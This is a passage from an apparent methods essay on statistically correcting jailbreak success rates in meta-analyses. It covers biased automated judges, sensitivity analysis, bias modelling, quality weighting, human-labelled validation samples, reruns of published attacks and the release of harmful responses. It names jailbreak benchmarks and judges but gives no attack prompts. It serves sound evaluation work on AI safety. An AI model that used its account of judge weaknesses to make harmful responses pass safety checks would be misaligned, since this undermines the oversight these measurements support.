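In the loose-judge example, SE is 0.15 and df is 197, so f is 0.58 and the robustness value for zero is 44%. The judge explains 37% of the remaining variation in results and 24% of the remaining variation in attack type. Both are below 44%, and the estimate would stay above zero after correcting for the judge. But the judge accounts for 0.73 of the estimated 1.23, so a high robustness value for zero doesn't rule out a bias larger than the true effect. The robustness value for halving the estimate, calculated by replacing f with f/2, is only 25%.

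These formulas are exact for ordinary regression. They approximate a random-effects meta-regression well if τ² is large enough to make the weights nearly equal. Results in a meta-regression also contain sampling error, which study quality cannot explain. In the example, sampling error makes up 9% of the remaining variation, so s_y cannot exceed 91%.

Cinelli and Hazlett decide which shares are plausible by comparing the hidden variable with a recorded one. In their example, a survey in Darfur, people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of pro-peace attitudes. The robustness value was 13.9%. Within a village, the attackers knew almost nothing about the people they harmed, but they targeted women for sexual violence, so gender was probably the strongest influence on who was harmed. A hidden variable three times as strong as gender would still have left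 about a third of the estimate.

Leaving out the hidden variable also distorts the recorded variable's observed strength, so the comparison can't use that strength in the formula without a correction. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a case with no true effect, in which the hidden and recorded variables were equally strong. The regression estimated an effect of 0.5. The simple comparison reduced this to 0.31, while their corrected bound reduced it to the true value of zero.

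Even the corrected bound can be far too small if the recorded variable is weak. In the loose-judge example, venue explains about 1% of the variation in attack type and 1% of the variation in results. A hidden variable as strong as venue could cause a bias of about 0.02, but the real bias is 0.73. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that weak comparison variables make results look robust, and they decline to set a universal threshold for a safe robustness value.

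Their bound also treats the hidden variable as unrelated to the recorded ones, or considers only the part that the recorded ones do not predict, but a proxy for quality is supposed to be related to quality. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2022) developed a method that allows for this relationship in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*. They regress the moderator on the recorded and hidden variables together, then divide the spread of the hidden variables' contribution by that of the recorded ones. The breakdown point is the smallest value of this ratio that could overturn the conclusion. When they applied the method to a study of the American frontier's influence on present-day beliefs, the results based on questionnaires were often fragile, while those based on elections and property taxes were more robust.

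This ratio is infinite when the only recorded feature is a good proxy, because venue adds nothing to the prediction of attack type once the regression includes the judge. The true ratio therefore exceeds any breakdown point. This means the argument that "the judge cannot matter more than venue does" fails for the kind of proxy an analyst would want. A better comparison is with a feature that itself influences the choice of attack, such as the team's computing budget, if papers report it.

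### The share of studies with a high true rate

A pooled average can hide the fact that some studies would still show a meaningful effect after a correction. Mathur and VanderWeele (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Meta-Analyses*, estimate the share of studies whose true effects exceed a threshold. They assume that the bias follows a bell curve across studies and is independent of the true effects. If m is the pooled average, μ the mean bias, σ² the variance of the bias and t the threshold, then

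share above t = 1 − Φ((t + μ − m) / √(τ² − σ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The assumed σ² must be smaller than τ², because the bias cannot vary more than the results do.

Their example pools 20 observational studies of soy and breast cancer, with an average risk ratio of 0.82 for women who ate more soy. For fewer than 10% of the studies to have a true ratio below 0.90, bias would have to have shifted the ratio by a factor of 1.63 in every study. An unmeasured trait could produce that much bias if it were associated with both soy intake and cancer by risk ratios of 2.64 each.

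That last step does not work for success rates. Each soy study compares two groups of women, and the bias comes from differences between them. An attack success rate describes only one group of responses, and the bias comes from the judge. The analyst can keep the formula for the share but has to make an assumption about judge bias directly, on the log-odds scale.

Suppose the pooled average is 1.2 in log-odds, a success rate of 77%, and the between-study variance τ² is 1.5. Without bias, 84% of the studies would have a true success rate above 50%. If judges add 1.0 to the log-odds on average, with a variance of 0.5 across studies, the share falls to 58%. To bring the share down to 10%, judges would have to add 2.8 in every study.

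The assumption that bias is independent of the true result is also doubtful here, because the shift caused by a judge's errors depends on the true rate. For a single study, it is safer to vary the error rates themselves. If a paper reports a rate of 60%, solving the earlier formula for judge error gives a true rate of (0.6 − FPR)/(TPR − FPR):

| Judge's true positive rate | False positive rate of 5% | 20% | 40% |
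|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 61% | 53% | 36% |
| 80% | 73% | 67% | 50% |

Ignoring sampling error, the reported rate of 60% also rules out any better-than-chance judge that counts more than 60% of failed attempts as successes, because such a judge would report a rate above 60% even if the attack never worked.

Papers that compare two attacks do supply an effect, so the original method applies more directly to them. It uses risk ratios, so the analyst has to convert odds ratios first. *How likely is unmeasured confounding to explain meta-analysis-derived associations* (2025) applied the method to substance use and HIV risk, and converted odds ratios by taking their square roots. This approximation is poor when attacks succeed very often. Success rates of 90% and 60% give an odds ratio of 6, whose square root is 2.4, but the risk ratio is 1.5. Jailbreak analysts should calculate risk ratios from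 the counts instead. The paper also notes that the method requires at least ten studies.

### Bringing in outside evidence

An analyst can choose a probability distribution for the bias and use it to correct each study, instead of trying many values. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, base the distributions on expert opinion. They first define the target question, then write a short protocol for an ideal version of each study. Internal bias comes from differences between the real study and its ideal version, such as a poor judge in a jailbreak paper. External bias comes from differences between the ideal version and the target question, such as a different number of jailbreak attempts.

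Experts give a mean and a variance for each bias. The analyst subtracts the means from the study's result and adds the variances to its uncertainty:

corrected result = y − μ_I − μ_E

weight = 1 / (v + σ²_I + σ²_E + τ²)

where I and E stand for internal and external. In *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, which used this approach, four assessors with quantitative expertise judged the internal biases, and four specialists in the treatment judged the external ones. After a group discussion, each assessor privately marked a range that was twice as likely to contain the true bias as not.

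Suppose an expert is about 67% confident that the judge in one jailbreak paper added between 0.5 and 2.5 to the log-odds of success. Under a normal distribution, this bias has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.03. If the paper reports a 90% success rate on 100 requests, the ordinary 95% interval is 82% to 95%. Correcting for the bias lowers the estimate to 67% and widens the interval to 19% to 94%.

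Turner and colleagues reanalysed eight studies of anti-D, an injection that protects the later babies of Rhesus-negative women from a blood disease. Only one was a randomised trial. Correcting for bias moved the pooled estimate about 10% further from no effect and almost tripled its variance. The method usually increases uncertainty, but it does not always make a treatment look weaker.

Pooling can make the corrected estimates look too certain, because the calculation treats the errors in different studies as independent and the uncertainty therefore shrinks as studies accumulate. With 30 equally weighted papers like the one above, the standard deviation of 1.03 would contribute only 0.19 to the uncertainty of the average. But if the experts are wrong about keyword lists in general, they are wrong about all 30 papers in the same direction, and the full 1.03 remains. Opinions about a shared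 type of judge should therefore enter the model as a single uncertain quantity, not separately for each paper.

Data from other meta-analyses can replace expert opinion. Welton and colleagues (2009) proposed a method that estimates the effect of a design flaw from a large collection of meta-analyses, then uses it to correct and down-weight the flawed studies in a new one. They assumed that flawed trials vary at least as much as sound ones. *Between-trial heterogeneity in meta-analyses may be partially explained by reported design characteristics* (Rhodes, Turner and colleagues, 2017) removes that restriction. In its model, the results of sound trials vary around the true effect with variance τ², and the results of other trials vary around the true effect plus a bias, with variance λτ².

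They fitted the model to 1,473 trials from 117 medical meta-analyses. Poor blinding, meaning that patients or staff may have known who received the treatment, was associated with a λ of 1.74 (interval 0.85 to 3.47). In the median meta-analysis, three design flaws together explained 37% of the variation between trials (interval 0% to 71%). Even with this many trials, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether flawed trials vary more than sound ones.

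Rhodes and colleagues combined trials at high risk of bias with trials whose risk was unclear. For random sequence generation, only 41 trials were at high risk and 736 were unclear, so the estimated effect of a "flaw" is mainly the effect of unclear reporting. That effect depends on what share of the unclear trials used bad methods.

### Why medical estimates of bias do not transfer

*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) combined 24 investigations of this kind. Its results are ratios of odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that trials with the flaw, or with unclear reporting of whether they had it, showed larger benefits.

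| Flaw or unclear report | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Generation of the random sequence | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) | 0.07 |
| Concealment of the next patient's treatment | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.97) | 0.11 |
| Double blinding, subjective outcomes | 0.77 (0.61 to 0.93) | 0.26 |
| Blinding of outcome assessors, subjective outcomes | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | 0.45 |

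These numbers could understate how much study quality matters for jailbreaks. Even the largest is less than a third of the 1.5 in the loose-judge example. A medical trial compares two groups, so an assessor who is too generous to both causes an error that largely cancels out, while the same generosity raises an attack success rate directly. Most jailbreak papers also have no counterpart to random sequences and concealed assignments.

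The medical estimates are credible because they come from comparing flawed and sound trials within the same clinical question. Page and colleagues excluded studies that regressed results on quality across unrelated trials, because those trials also differed in their treatments and outcomes. A comparable estimate for jailbreaks would need many meta-analyses of closely matched papers, and those meta-analyses do not exist yet.

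Bias was larger when the outcome depended on someone's judgement. That pattern does carry over, because deciding whether a response gives useful help with a harmful request also takes judgement.

### Treating unclear quality as a hidden category

Another approach is to give each study a probability of being unsound and estimate that probability together with everything else. Dias and colleagues, whose work Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, list among the methods of bias adjustment, did this in 2010 for medical trials with unclear methods. Applied to jailbreaks, the model is

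y = β0 + β1x + γz + u + e

where z is 1 if the study used a loose judge and 0 if it used a strict one. For unclear studies, z is 1 with probability π1 if the study tests automated attacks and π0 if it tests hand-written ones.

If enough papers of each type name their judges, those papers reveal γ and help to estimate the two probabilities. The model then works much like multiple imputation. If no paper names its judge, the average difference between the two types of attack reveals only the sum

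β1 + γ(π1 − π0)

and many combinations of values fit equally well. The unadjusted difference in the loose-judge example was 1.25, and with γ at 1.5 it has at least two explanations:

| | True advantage of automated attacks | Loose judges, automated | Loose judges, hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal judges | 0.5 | 80% | 30% |
| Equal judges | 1.25 | 55% | 55% |

With slightly different values of τ², both explanations also imply about the same amount of scatter, so only its shape can distinguish them. If the judges are unequal, most automated studies have inflated results and a minority have lower ones, while most hand-written studies have accurate results and a minority have higher ones. The skewness (lopsidedness) of the two groups would then differ by about 0.5. With 100 studies of each type, the standard error of that difference is about 0.35, so even 200 studies would not be enough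 to tell the explanations apart reliably. Results can also be skewed for reasons unrelated to the judges.

The estimate therefore depends mostly on the prior, the distribution the analyst assumes for the unknown quantities before seeing the data. With γ at 1.5, a prior centred on no gap between the types gives an advantage of about 1.25. Centring it on a gap of 30 points gives 0.80, and centring it on 50 points gives 0.50. With more studies, these estimates would converge slowly, and only if the true results follow a bell curve.

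When no categories are known, a hidden-category model is therefore a sensitivity table with probabilities attached. It can still be useful, because its interval includes the uncertainty about the judges. But analysts should publish the results under several priors. If the model estimates the probability that a particular paper used a loose judge, they should not describe that estimate as a finding about the paper.

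### Extrapolating to an ideal study

Zhang, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2023), in *Towards more scientific meta-analyses*, argue that readers want the result of a perfect study, but the usual average gives the typical result of the imperfect studies that researchers happened to run. They instead regress results on a quality score and report the prediction for the highest possible score, following a 1990 proposal by Donald Rubin, a co-author.

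In their main simulation, the true effect was 20, quality ran from 0 to 10, and each missing point of quality lowered a study's result by 2. With 20 studies, the random-effects average was 14.8, with an interval from 13.9 to 15.6. Restricting the analysis to studies with the best scores raised the average to 18.5. The extrapolation gave 20.0, with an interval from 17.9 to 22.0.

The simulation gave the regression two advantages that a jailbreak analyst would lack: every study's quality was scored without error, and the effect of quality was linear. If the quality scores had had a reliability of 0.5, the regression would have predicted about 17 on average.

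The shape of the fitted curve matters most when no study comes close to the ideal. Suppose jailbreak studies with quality scores of 0, 1 and 2 have average log-odds of success of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2, and an ideal study would score 4. A straight line predicts a success rate of 59% for the ideal study. A curve in which each one-point improvement has 60% of the effect of the last predicts 71%, and a quadratic curve, which turns upward after a score of 3, predicts 77%. The data hardly favour one of these shapes over another.

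Zhang and colleagues also reanalysed 25 trials of diet and exercise programmes for children. The published average was a small reduction in a standardised measure of body mass, −0.05, with an interval from −0.10 to −0.01. Only three trials had a low risk of bias. The regression predicted an effect of 0.01 for such a trial, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.19. Treating the three levels of risk as evenly spaced narrowed the interval to between −0.07 and 0.09. Using only the three low-risk trials gave 0.00, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.05, so in this case they were more informative by themselves than the regression on all 25. Where a few jailbreak papers clearly have sound judges, an analyst should report their average next to any extrapolation.

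### The dispute over weighting by quality

Greenland and O'Rourke argued in 2001 that giving better studies more weight, which many analysts prefer to modeling the effect of quality, leaves the estimate biased because the flawed studies still contribute to it. They would accept such weights only if the reduction in variance made up for the bias, and they prefer a regression on the separate items of quality. Turner and colleagues add that many items in a quality score are unrelated to bias, and that weighting doesn't account for the direction of the bias.

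The epidemiologist Suhail Doi defends quality weights and, with colleagues, developed a "quality-effects" model that uses them. Doi objects that conventional random-effects models discard what reviewers know about the studies. Doi also argues that earlier critics judged quality scores by how well they track both the size and direction of bias, but that the scores can be used in other ways.

A small example can test both positions. Ten sound studies and ten unsound ones estimate the same quantity, and each result has random error with a variance of 1, in addition to any bias. One analyst weights all 20 equally, another gives unsound studies half the weight of sound ones, and a third uses a regression to predict the result of a sound study. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error, which combines bias and random error.

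| Method | Bias if unsound studies are all 1.5 too high | Typical error | Typical error if they are 1.5 too high or too low at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Half weight for unsound studies | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Regression on quality | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

When the unsound studies all err upward, Greenland and O'Rourke are right that the regression is much more accurate, since half weights leave two thirds of the bias. When the errors go in both directions, there is no average bias to remove, and weighting does best because it reduces the influence of the noisiest studies. Weighting also does best when the bias is in one direction but small, about 0.2 to 0.6 in this example.

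Unreliable quality labels increase the bias of both methods. If 20% of the labels in each group are wrong, the bias is 0.3 for the regression and 0.6 for the half weights.

Loose judges mostly push success rates upward, and by more than 0.6 if they resemble keyword lists, so the case for regression is stronger in jailbreak research, especially when the aim is to compare two types of attack. Suppose the analyst in the loose-judge example knew every study's judge and gave half weight to the studies with loose ones. The loose judges' share of the weight would fall from 80% to 67% among studies of automated attacks, and from 30% to 18% among studies of hand-written ones. Because the gap between these shares would barely change, the estimated difference between the attack types would fall only from 1.25 to 1.24. A regression that included the same information about the judges would give the true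 difference of 0.5.

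## Measuring quality directly in a sample of studies

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst has to assume how much the judges differ, but can replace that assumption with an estimate by measuring the judges in some of the studies. In this two-stage design, the analyst first records the reported result and an easily obtained proxy for quality in every study, then measures quality directly in a random sample of them.

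### Drawing the sample

The analysis has four steps:

1. Draw studies at random from the pool, separately for each type of attack.
2. Remeasure each drawn study's success rate with a sound judge, and subtract it from the reported rate, with both in log-odds. The difference is the study's judge error.
3. Within the sample, regress judge error on attack type and the proxy. Use this regression to predict the judge error of every study in the pool.
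4. Subtract the predicted errors from the reported results, and fit the meta-regression to what remains.

In the loose-judge example, with 100 studies of each type, a random sample would show an average judge error of about 1.2 for automated attacks and 0.45 for hand-written ones. Subtracting the difference of 0.75 from the unadjusted estimate of 1.25 gives the true value of 0.5.

Measuring quality in the sample removes the bias here even without a proxy. Adding a proxy narrows the interval, because it helps predict which unmeasured studies have large errors. A proxy that fails the earlier tests therefore makes the estimate slightly less precise at worst, whereas in an ordinary meta-regression it could enlarge or reverse the bias.

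The 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by about

1.96 × √(2(τ² + v)/N + 2s²(1/n − 1/N))

Here N is the number of studies of each type in the pool, n is the number of each type that the analyst measures, and s² is the variance of judge error that the proxy does not predict. In this formula, τ² excludes differences between judges. The table applies the formula to the loose-judge example, with τ² + v = 0.7.

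| Studies measured (half of each type) | Measured studies alone | All 200 studies, no proxy | All 200 studies, strong venue proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.73 | ±0.58 | ±0.42 |
| 40 | ±0.52 | ±0.43 | ±0.33 |
| 80 | ±0.37 | ±0.32 | ±0.27 |
| 200 | ±0.23 | ±0.23 | ±0.23 |

Measuring 40 studies and using the strong proxy for the rest gives a narrower interval than measuring 80 and ignoring the rest. The weak venue proxy hardly helps. With 40 measured studies, the interval is ±0.42 with that proxy and ±0.43 with no proxy. All these figures assume that remeasurement is exact, and those for 20 studies are somewhat optimistic because 20 is too few to estimate the regression in step 3 well.

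An analyst can choose n by first measuring about ten studies to estimate s², then solving the formula for the n that gives the width the question requires. If the pool has only 20 papers, the analyst should try to measure them all. The standard errors from step 4 are too small because they are calculated as if the predicted errors were known. The analyst can get a better interval by resampling the studies many times and repeating steps 3 and 4 on each resample.

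Papers with public code are the easiest to measure, but they can give a biased estimate of quality. In the example, 55% of all the studies use loose judges. Suppose only 30% of the studies with public code do, because careful authors are more likely to share their code. The unadjusted average success rate is 49%, and the true average is 30%. A random sample would correct the average to about 30%, but a sample of papers with code would correct it only to 38%, however many papers it included.

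The analyst can sample papers with and without code separately, and weight each group by its share of the pool. Refusals can also bias the sample. If the analyst asks 40 teams for their responses and only 25 agree, those 25 may be the more careful ones. The analyst should report how many refused and try to rerun some of the missing studies.

### Rejudging saved responses

The easiest way to remeasure a study is to score its saved responses again, which requires no new attacks. Nguyen and colleagues point out that judges must score the same saved responses to be compared fairly.

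*SoK* shows how much one detail of the judging can matter. Its researchers ran one attack on Qwen3 8B, using four helper models to write the attack prompts. They saved 97 responses for one helper and 100 for each of the others. They scored every response twice with the HarmBench classifier, a widely used judge that takes a description of the harmful behaviour along with the response. The description was the full attack prompt in one scoring and the original harmful request in the other. They also had GPT-4.1 mini score each response without any description.

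| Helper model | Classifier given the attack prompt | Classifier given the original request | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.8% | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | 10.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.0% | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 89.0% | 18.0% | 61.0% |

The two classifier scores differ by between 3.6 and 5.3 in log-odds, at least twice the shift of 1.5 in the loose-judge example. Two papers could therefore name the same judge and report very different rates for identical responses. Coders should record both the judge and the text it received.

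The experiment has no human labels, so we cannot tell which score is closest to the truth. A classifier shown the attack prompt may count harmful wording that the model did not produce, while one shown the original request may miss answers to a disguised version. Nguyen and colleagues make the general point that finding a judge's mistakes requires independent labels for individual responses. In a two-stage design, people should therefore label at least some of the responses from each sampled study.

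Labelling 50 responses from a study with a true rate of 30% gives an estimate of its log-odds with a variance of about 0.1, which is small compared with the between-study variance in judge error, about 0.4 in the example. Labelling 10 responses gives a variance of about 0.5. For a fixed number of labels, spreading them over more studies usually gives a better estimate, but each extra study requires another request to its authors. Labelling 50 responses from each of 40 studies would require 2,000 labels, or about 67 hours at two minutes each.

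### How often automated judges agree with people

Mu's September 2026 comparison tested six automated judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The first set had 400 responses to five attacks on four models. Three people had labelled each response as failed, partly successful or successful. Mu counted partial successes as successes. The second set had 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to eight attacks, with no outright refusals and 73 successes. Five of the judges ran on the same language model, so differences among them came from their procedures. The sixth was the HarmBench classifier.

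JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels most often, 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second. StrongReject, which rates how specific and convincing a response is, came second, at 89.5% and 93.0%. The makers of JADES built the first set, which may have favoured their judge, but JADES also led on the second, which came from the makers of a judge that competes with both.

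*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier and three small language models against the majority labels of three people on 596 responses. The table combines results from both papers, with error rates and reported rates calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Judge | True positive rate | False positive rate | Rate it reports | Rate from human labels |
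|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES (Mu, second set) | 91.8% | 3.9% | 23.3% | 22.1% |
| StrongReject (Mu, second set) | 89.0% | 5.8% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| JailbreakBench (Mu, second set) | 75.3% | 11.7% | 25.8% | 22.1% |
| HarmBench classifier (Gao) | 97.4% | 16.0% | 52.9% | 45.3% |
| Phi-3.5 mini (Gao) | 64.8% | 12.6% | 36.2% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Gao) | 17.4% | 0.9% | 8.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B (Gao) | 5.9% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 45.3% |

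The same 596 responses would give an ASR ranging from 3.0% to 52.9%. Gao did not tune the instructions for the three language models, so better wording might have raised their true positive rates.

A judge can get the overall success rate nearly right while misclassifying many individual cases. JailbreakBench's judge missed a quarter of the successes in Mu's second set, but its false positives slightly outnumbered these misses, so the success rate it reported was only 3.7 points too high. With the same error rates, it would report 13% for an attack that succeeds 2% of the time and 63% for one that succeeds 80% of the time.

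These error rates are only a rough guide to how the judges perform in other papers, because Mu's figures depend on the language model that ran the judges and both of Mu's sets are only in English.

### Correcting a reported rate

Once human labels have given a judge's error rates, the earlier formula for judge error can be turned around to estimate the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. For a reported rate of 0.235, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, it gives 0.035/0.7 = 0.05. If the FPR is 0.15 instead, it gives 0.085/0.75, or about 0.11, so an error of five percentage points in the FPR more than doubles the estimate.

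Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate:

[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m0 + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m1] / (TPR − FPR)²

In this formula, n is the number of responses the judge scored, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of failures and successes in the labelled sample. Suppose the reported 0.235 comes from 1,000 responses, and people have labelled 100 failures and 100 successes. The corrected rate of 5% then has a 95% interval from 0% to about 16%. Scoring more responses with the same judge would barely narrow this interval. With 400 labelled failures, its upper end would fall to about 12%.

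The way people choose responses to label also affects the estimated FPR. In the same example, labelling 100 responses that the judge passed and 100 that it rejected would make the FPR look like 45% instead of 20%, because the judge passed far fewer than half of all responses. The analyst must either choose responses at random or weight the labels to undo the selection.

The correction can raise a rate as well as lower it. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026), an annotator labelled 120 responses to a spoken jailbreak. The judge had missed 13 of 99 successes and counted 2 of 21 failures as successes. Correcting for these errors raised the reported success rate from 76.7% to 86.8%, with an approximate range of 83% to 95%.

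The formula can give impossible values when there are too few labels or the judge is poor. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had three labelled negatives for one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected values exceeded 100%, and the researchers treated them as a warning rather than estimates.

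Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of responses it marks as successes that people also count as successes. Precision depends on how often the attack succeeds, so a value measured on one attack does not apply to others. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 83.5% when 45% of responses were successes. If the true rate were 5%, the classifier would report about 20%, and Gao's correction would lower this only to 17%.

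Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula for this reason. They simulated a true rate of 50% with labelled samples whose rates ran from 25% to 75%, and only this formula stayed unbiased among the corrections they compared. However, it requires the judge to have the same TPR and FPR in the labelled sample as in the sample being corrected.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how correcting a judge's scores can mislead when its error rates differ between models. Two models answered biology questions, and Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval from 49.3 to 19.4 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a true positive rate minus false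 positive rate of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

A judge that handles translated text differently from plain English could cause the same reversal between two jailbreaks. The labelled sample therefore needs responses from each type of attack. Fiedler recommends reporting the true positive rate minus the false positive rate for each group, with intervals, and making weaker claims when the values are low or far apart.

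Fiedler's results favour another estimator, PPI++, which starts from the human labels:

α = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the labelled sample)

The analyst chooses λ to minimise the variance. When the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the biology comparison, this method put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points. The direction was right, but the estimate was too large and its interval excluded the true difference.

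PPI++ is usually safer than the Rogan–Gladen formula when people label a random sample of a study's own responses, because random sampling makes the labelled responses representative. If the labels come from responses with a different success rate, PPI++ can be biased, but the Rogan–Gladen formula still works as long as the error rates are the same in both sets of responses.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the pooled estimate

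When several papers use the same judge, an error in its estimated FPR affects all of them. An FPR estimated at 20% from 100 labelled failures has a standard error of 4 points. At a true rate of 5%, this adds about 5.4 points of standard error to the corrected rate. Averaging 30 papers that share the judge does not reduce this error.

Resampling can account for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automated judge to estimate how often comments from different peer reviewers were similar. Each of 10,000 rounds resampled the 82 papers under review, drew new error rates for the judge from the range its labelled sample allowed, and recalculated the corrected similarity rate. An analyst pooling jailbreak studies could do the same, drawing one pair of error rates per judge in each round and refitting the meta-regression.

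The analyst can also build the correction into the binomial model:

s ~ Binomial(n, FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α), where ln(α/(1 − α)) = β0 + β1x + u

This keeps every true rate between 0% and 100%, which correcting each study separately does not guarantee. The same model uses the labelled responses to estimate TPR and FPR. If a study counts a request as a success when any of several responses passes, the error rates must apply to that whole procedure.

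### Rerunning studies

If the authors did not save the model's responses, someone has to run the attack again. Rerunning it takes more work than rejudging saved responses, but it can also reveal mistakes in the original experiment and success rates that were high by luck.

*Jailbreak Foundry* provides the largest set of reruns. Across 30 attacks, the rerun success rate averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published rate. The individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points, and their average absolute size was 5.7 points. Chance alone could produce an average gap of that size. Two tests that each used a different set of 50 requests, with a true success rate of 85%, would also differ by 5.7 points on average.

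The average of 0.26 is somewhat too favourable because the researchers made a second attempt only when a rerun fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, never when it came out too high. Second attempts on six attacks cut their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without them, the overall average would have been about 1.5 points below the published rates.

Close agreement also does not show that the published rates were accurate. The researchers used each paper's own judge where feasible, so a judge that counted too many failures as successes would have inflated both the published rate and the rerun rate. Three of the original papers had used human judges, and the researchers replaced those judges with GPT-4o. The rerun rates for these papers were within 6 points of the published ones, which is mildly reassuring about GPT-4o, although errors in both directions could have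 cancelled out.

The same experiments give another reason to be careful with papers that have public code. For five attacks, the researchers compared reruns based on the paper alone with reruns that also used the authors' code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. For one attack, the code made a difference of 48.6 percentage points. The five attacks were not chosen at random and included those with the largest gains over their published rates. Still, a low rate in a rerun without code is weak evidence that the original study was poor, because the paper may only have left out some details.

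For a two-stage analysis, the most useful rerun is one in which people label the responses. The analyst can then measure the success rate without relying on the original judge and, if they can run that judge on the new responses, measure its error rates too.

### Releasing individual responses

Much of this work would be easier if researchers routinely published the models' responses. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that they publish each test item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score.

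The researchers proposing a shared archive argue that it requires only modest work from each team, because the responses already exist and the team only has to convert, check and upload them. They acknowledge that the archive also needs continuing work on storage, access and coordination. They also discuss the objection that published test items could end up in training data and make later scores meaningless, and reply that researchers can hold some items back, delay publication or restrict access to verified users.

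The earlier objection about dangerous instructions also applies to jailbreaks. The proposal asks for release only "whenever legally and ethically feasible" and does not discuss harmful content separately. Gao published overall results but withheld the labels for individual responses to avoid redistributing harmful text. The *SoK* team, however, published 166,200 records of responses to harmful requests, along with the judges' scores.

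The objection is strongest for requests about weapons or other serious harms, and weak for responses that contain nothing useful. Withholding only the most dangerous responses would protect the public but could bias a validation sample, since judges may make different mistakes on those requests. Restricted access avoids this bias because approved researchers can see responses in every category.

A two-stage analysis needs perhaps 50 randomly chosen responses from each sampled study. Authors can share these privately under an agreement, so full public release is unnecessary. If they cannot share the responses, they can run the analyst's judge on their own computers and return the scores. They could also label the responses themselves, following the analyst's instructions and without seeing the original judge's verdicts, though they would have an interest in the outcome.
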